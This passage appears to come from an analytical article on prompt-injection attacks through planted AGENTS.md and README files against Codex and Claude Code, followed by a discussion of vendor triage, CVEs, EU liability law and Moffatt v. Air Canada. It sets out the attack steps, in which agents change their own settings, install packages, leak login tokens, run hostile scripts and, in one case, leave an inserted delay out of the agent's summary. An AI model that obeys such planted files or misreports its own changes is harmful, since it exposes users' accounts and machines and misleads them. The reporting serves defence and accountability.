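1. The user opens Codex in the Downloads folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in folders it trusts, and Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there.
2. The user asks for anything at all.
3. Codex reads the file, which looks like 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidelines.
4. Before starting the task, Codex adds the attacker's server to its own settings and installs the package.
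5. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions run the attacker's command in every project.

This worked in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. Codex refused a short request to install the package.

Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote their own version of the file, which presented a settings change as a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server. Claude made the change about half the time, which let the researchers use the token to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code within the same session.

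Forever sells software that monitors agents, so it benefits from alarming results. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of attempts or say which permission settings Codex had. The settings matter because Codex's standard mode should block commands from changing them unless the user approves. Still, the original file came from a real computer, and running a coding agent in the Downloads folder isn't rare. About half of Forever's customers do it at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 launches of Claude Code there.

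The researchers concluded, "There is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch." They said the agent is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. They advise users not to start an agent in Downloads, to read any instruction file that someone else wrote, to keep approvals and sandboxes on, and to replace the login token if they find a hostile file.

The comparison with a browser is weak. A browser that shows a phishing page leaves the decision to the person reading it, whereas Codex acted on the file itself. Browser makers also didn't leave phishing to users. They added warnings about known phishing sites, although the browser had no bug. OpenAI could make several changes of the same kind:

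- Codex could refuse to treat Downloads as trusted, at some inconvenience to people who really do keep projects there.
- It could show the user a new instruction file before following it, which would mean one more prompt to click through.
- It could block the agent from editing its own settings under any circumstances. NVIDIA already considers this mandatory.

A user can avoid the attack simply by working in another folder, but only if they have heard of it. Millions of people would have to learn the rule, while OpenAI could change a default once. If responsibility belongs to whoever could most easily prevent the harm, this case supports holding the product developer responsible. That does not settle whether OpenAI accepted the duty by contract or would be liable to the customer.

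Neither Help Net Security nor TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* includes a reply from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI did respond to an earlier, similar report. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a software library that wrote its own AGENTS.md file while Codex was setting up a project. The file made Codex insert a five-minute delay into the program and leave the delay out of its summary. OpenAI decided that the attack added no significant risk, because anyone who can slip a malicious library into a project can already run code. That was a fair answer to NVIDIA, but it doesn't apply to the Downloads case, where the attacker only needed to save a text file.

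Other attackers have targeted project files. Google Cloud describes a "coding challenge" containing a settings file that could make a code editor fetch and run hostile code. Security engines failed to detect it for several days, and Google linked it to a group it tracks.

### Bug or intended behaviour

When a researcher submits such a report, the company first decides whether it describes a security flaw. The decision affects whether the researcher gets a reward, whether the company promises a fix and whether customers hear about it. Companies have decided similar cases differently.

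| Report | How the company first treated it |
|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | A critical vulnerability, which Microsoft fixed |
| Leak through Copilot Chat, from Checkmarx | Not a vulnerability, so no promise of a fix |
| Uploads to an attacker's Claude account | A model safety issue, until Anthropic reversed the decision five days later |
| Image leak in Google Antigravity | Intended behaviour |
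| NVIDIA's AGENTS.md attack on Codex | No significant added risk |

Companies seem more willing to accept a security report when ordinary software has failed. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) notes that Anthropic issued three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files. The article reports on a different attack, Friendly Fire, which had no patch. In that attack, the AI Now Institute, a research group, added a note to a project's README file recommending a security script. When a user asked for a security check, Claude Code or Codex ran the script, and with it the attacker's program. The same text worked on four models from two companies, as long as the agent was in a mode that let it approve its own commands.

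AI Now argues that the weakness is in the design and that users have to change how they work. ITPro reports in *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't answer a request for comment before publication. Updating the model may not be enough, but running unfamiliar code in a sandbox with no network access would limit the damage, and a product developer can make that the default.

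Software flaws are given CVE numbers in a public catalogue, which security teams use to check which products need fixing. EchoLeak has one, CVE-2025-32711, even though customers had nothing to install. A behaviour that the developer considers intended may never get a number. The clerk's employer could then have fixed every listed flaw and still be exposed to the AGENTS.md attack, with no warning in its usual security reports.

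Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, make a similar distinction. Google's programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, rewards reports of attacks that make a product act on a victim's account or leak private data. It doesn't cover prompts that only get a model to produce forbidden text. This distinction is useful because it depends on the harm, not on whether the fault lies in the model or the code around it.

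### Contracts and the law

A company's advice to developers doesn't by itself become part of a contract. When Microsoft calls security a "shared responsibility" and makes developers responsible for validating inputs, it is describing how it expects people to use its tools. Who pays if developers don't follow that advice depends on the signed terms. OpenAI's standard warranties leave out "Elevated Risk" features, so customers get less contractual protection on some of the features most exposed to prompt injection. An employer that wants more protection has to negotiate for it, and could ask the supplier to report successful injections promptly, keep certain protections on by default and cover some of the losses. A small company buying a standard subscription will rarely have the bargaining power to get this.

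Two EU laws adopted in 2024 limit how much developers can leave to contracts. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and it takes effect in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72.
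- From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Manufacturers must also deal with vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period.

The Act probably covers Codex and Claude Code when they run on a developer's computer, but it may not cover an assistant that people use only through a website. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A company can't avoid this broad definition just by saying its agent obeyed a file as designed. But regulators and courts would still have to decide whether following a planted instruction counts as a vulnerability, and whether attackers were exploiting it in the Forever case, where the installation failed.

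The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It expressly covers software and AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. A product can be defective because of its design, and a court must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the victim by arguing that an attacker also contributed to the harm, or exclude that liability by contract.

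This remedy would not help the clerk's employer in the invoice case, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property and data used solely for professional purposes, as well as purely financial losses such as money sent to a criminal. A private user whose agent deleted family photographs would have a better claim. The European Commission also proposed a directive on negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The employer would therefore have to rely on its contract and on national law.

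The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI assistant involved no attacker. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

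The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere or address what a model developer owes its customers. It is more relevant to claims by outsiders, such as the employer's customers. Suppose a planted instruction makes the assistant send a customer a false payment demand from the employer's real email account, and the customer pays. The employer probably couldn't avoid a claim by blaming the assistant. It could argue that it took reasonable care and that a criminal deceived it. The customer's lawyer could then ask why the employer had ignored published advice to withhold the email tool or require approval.
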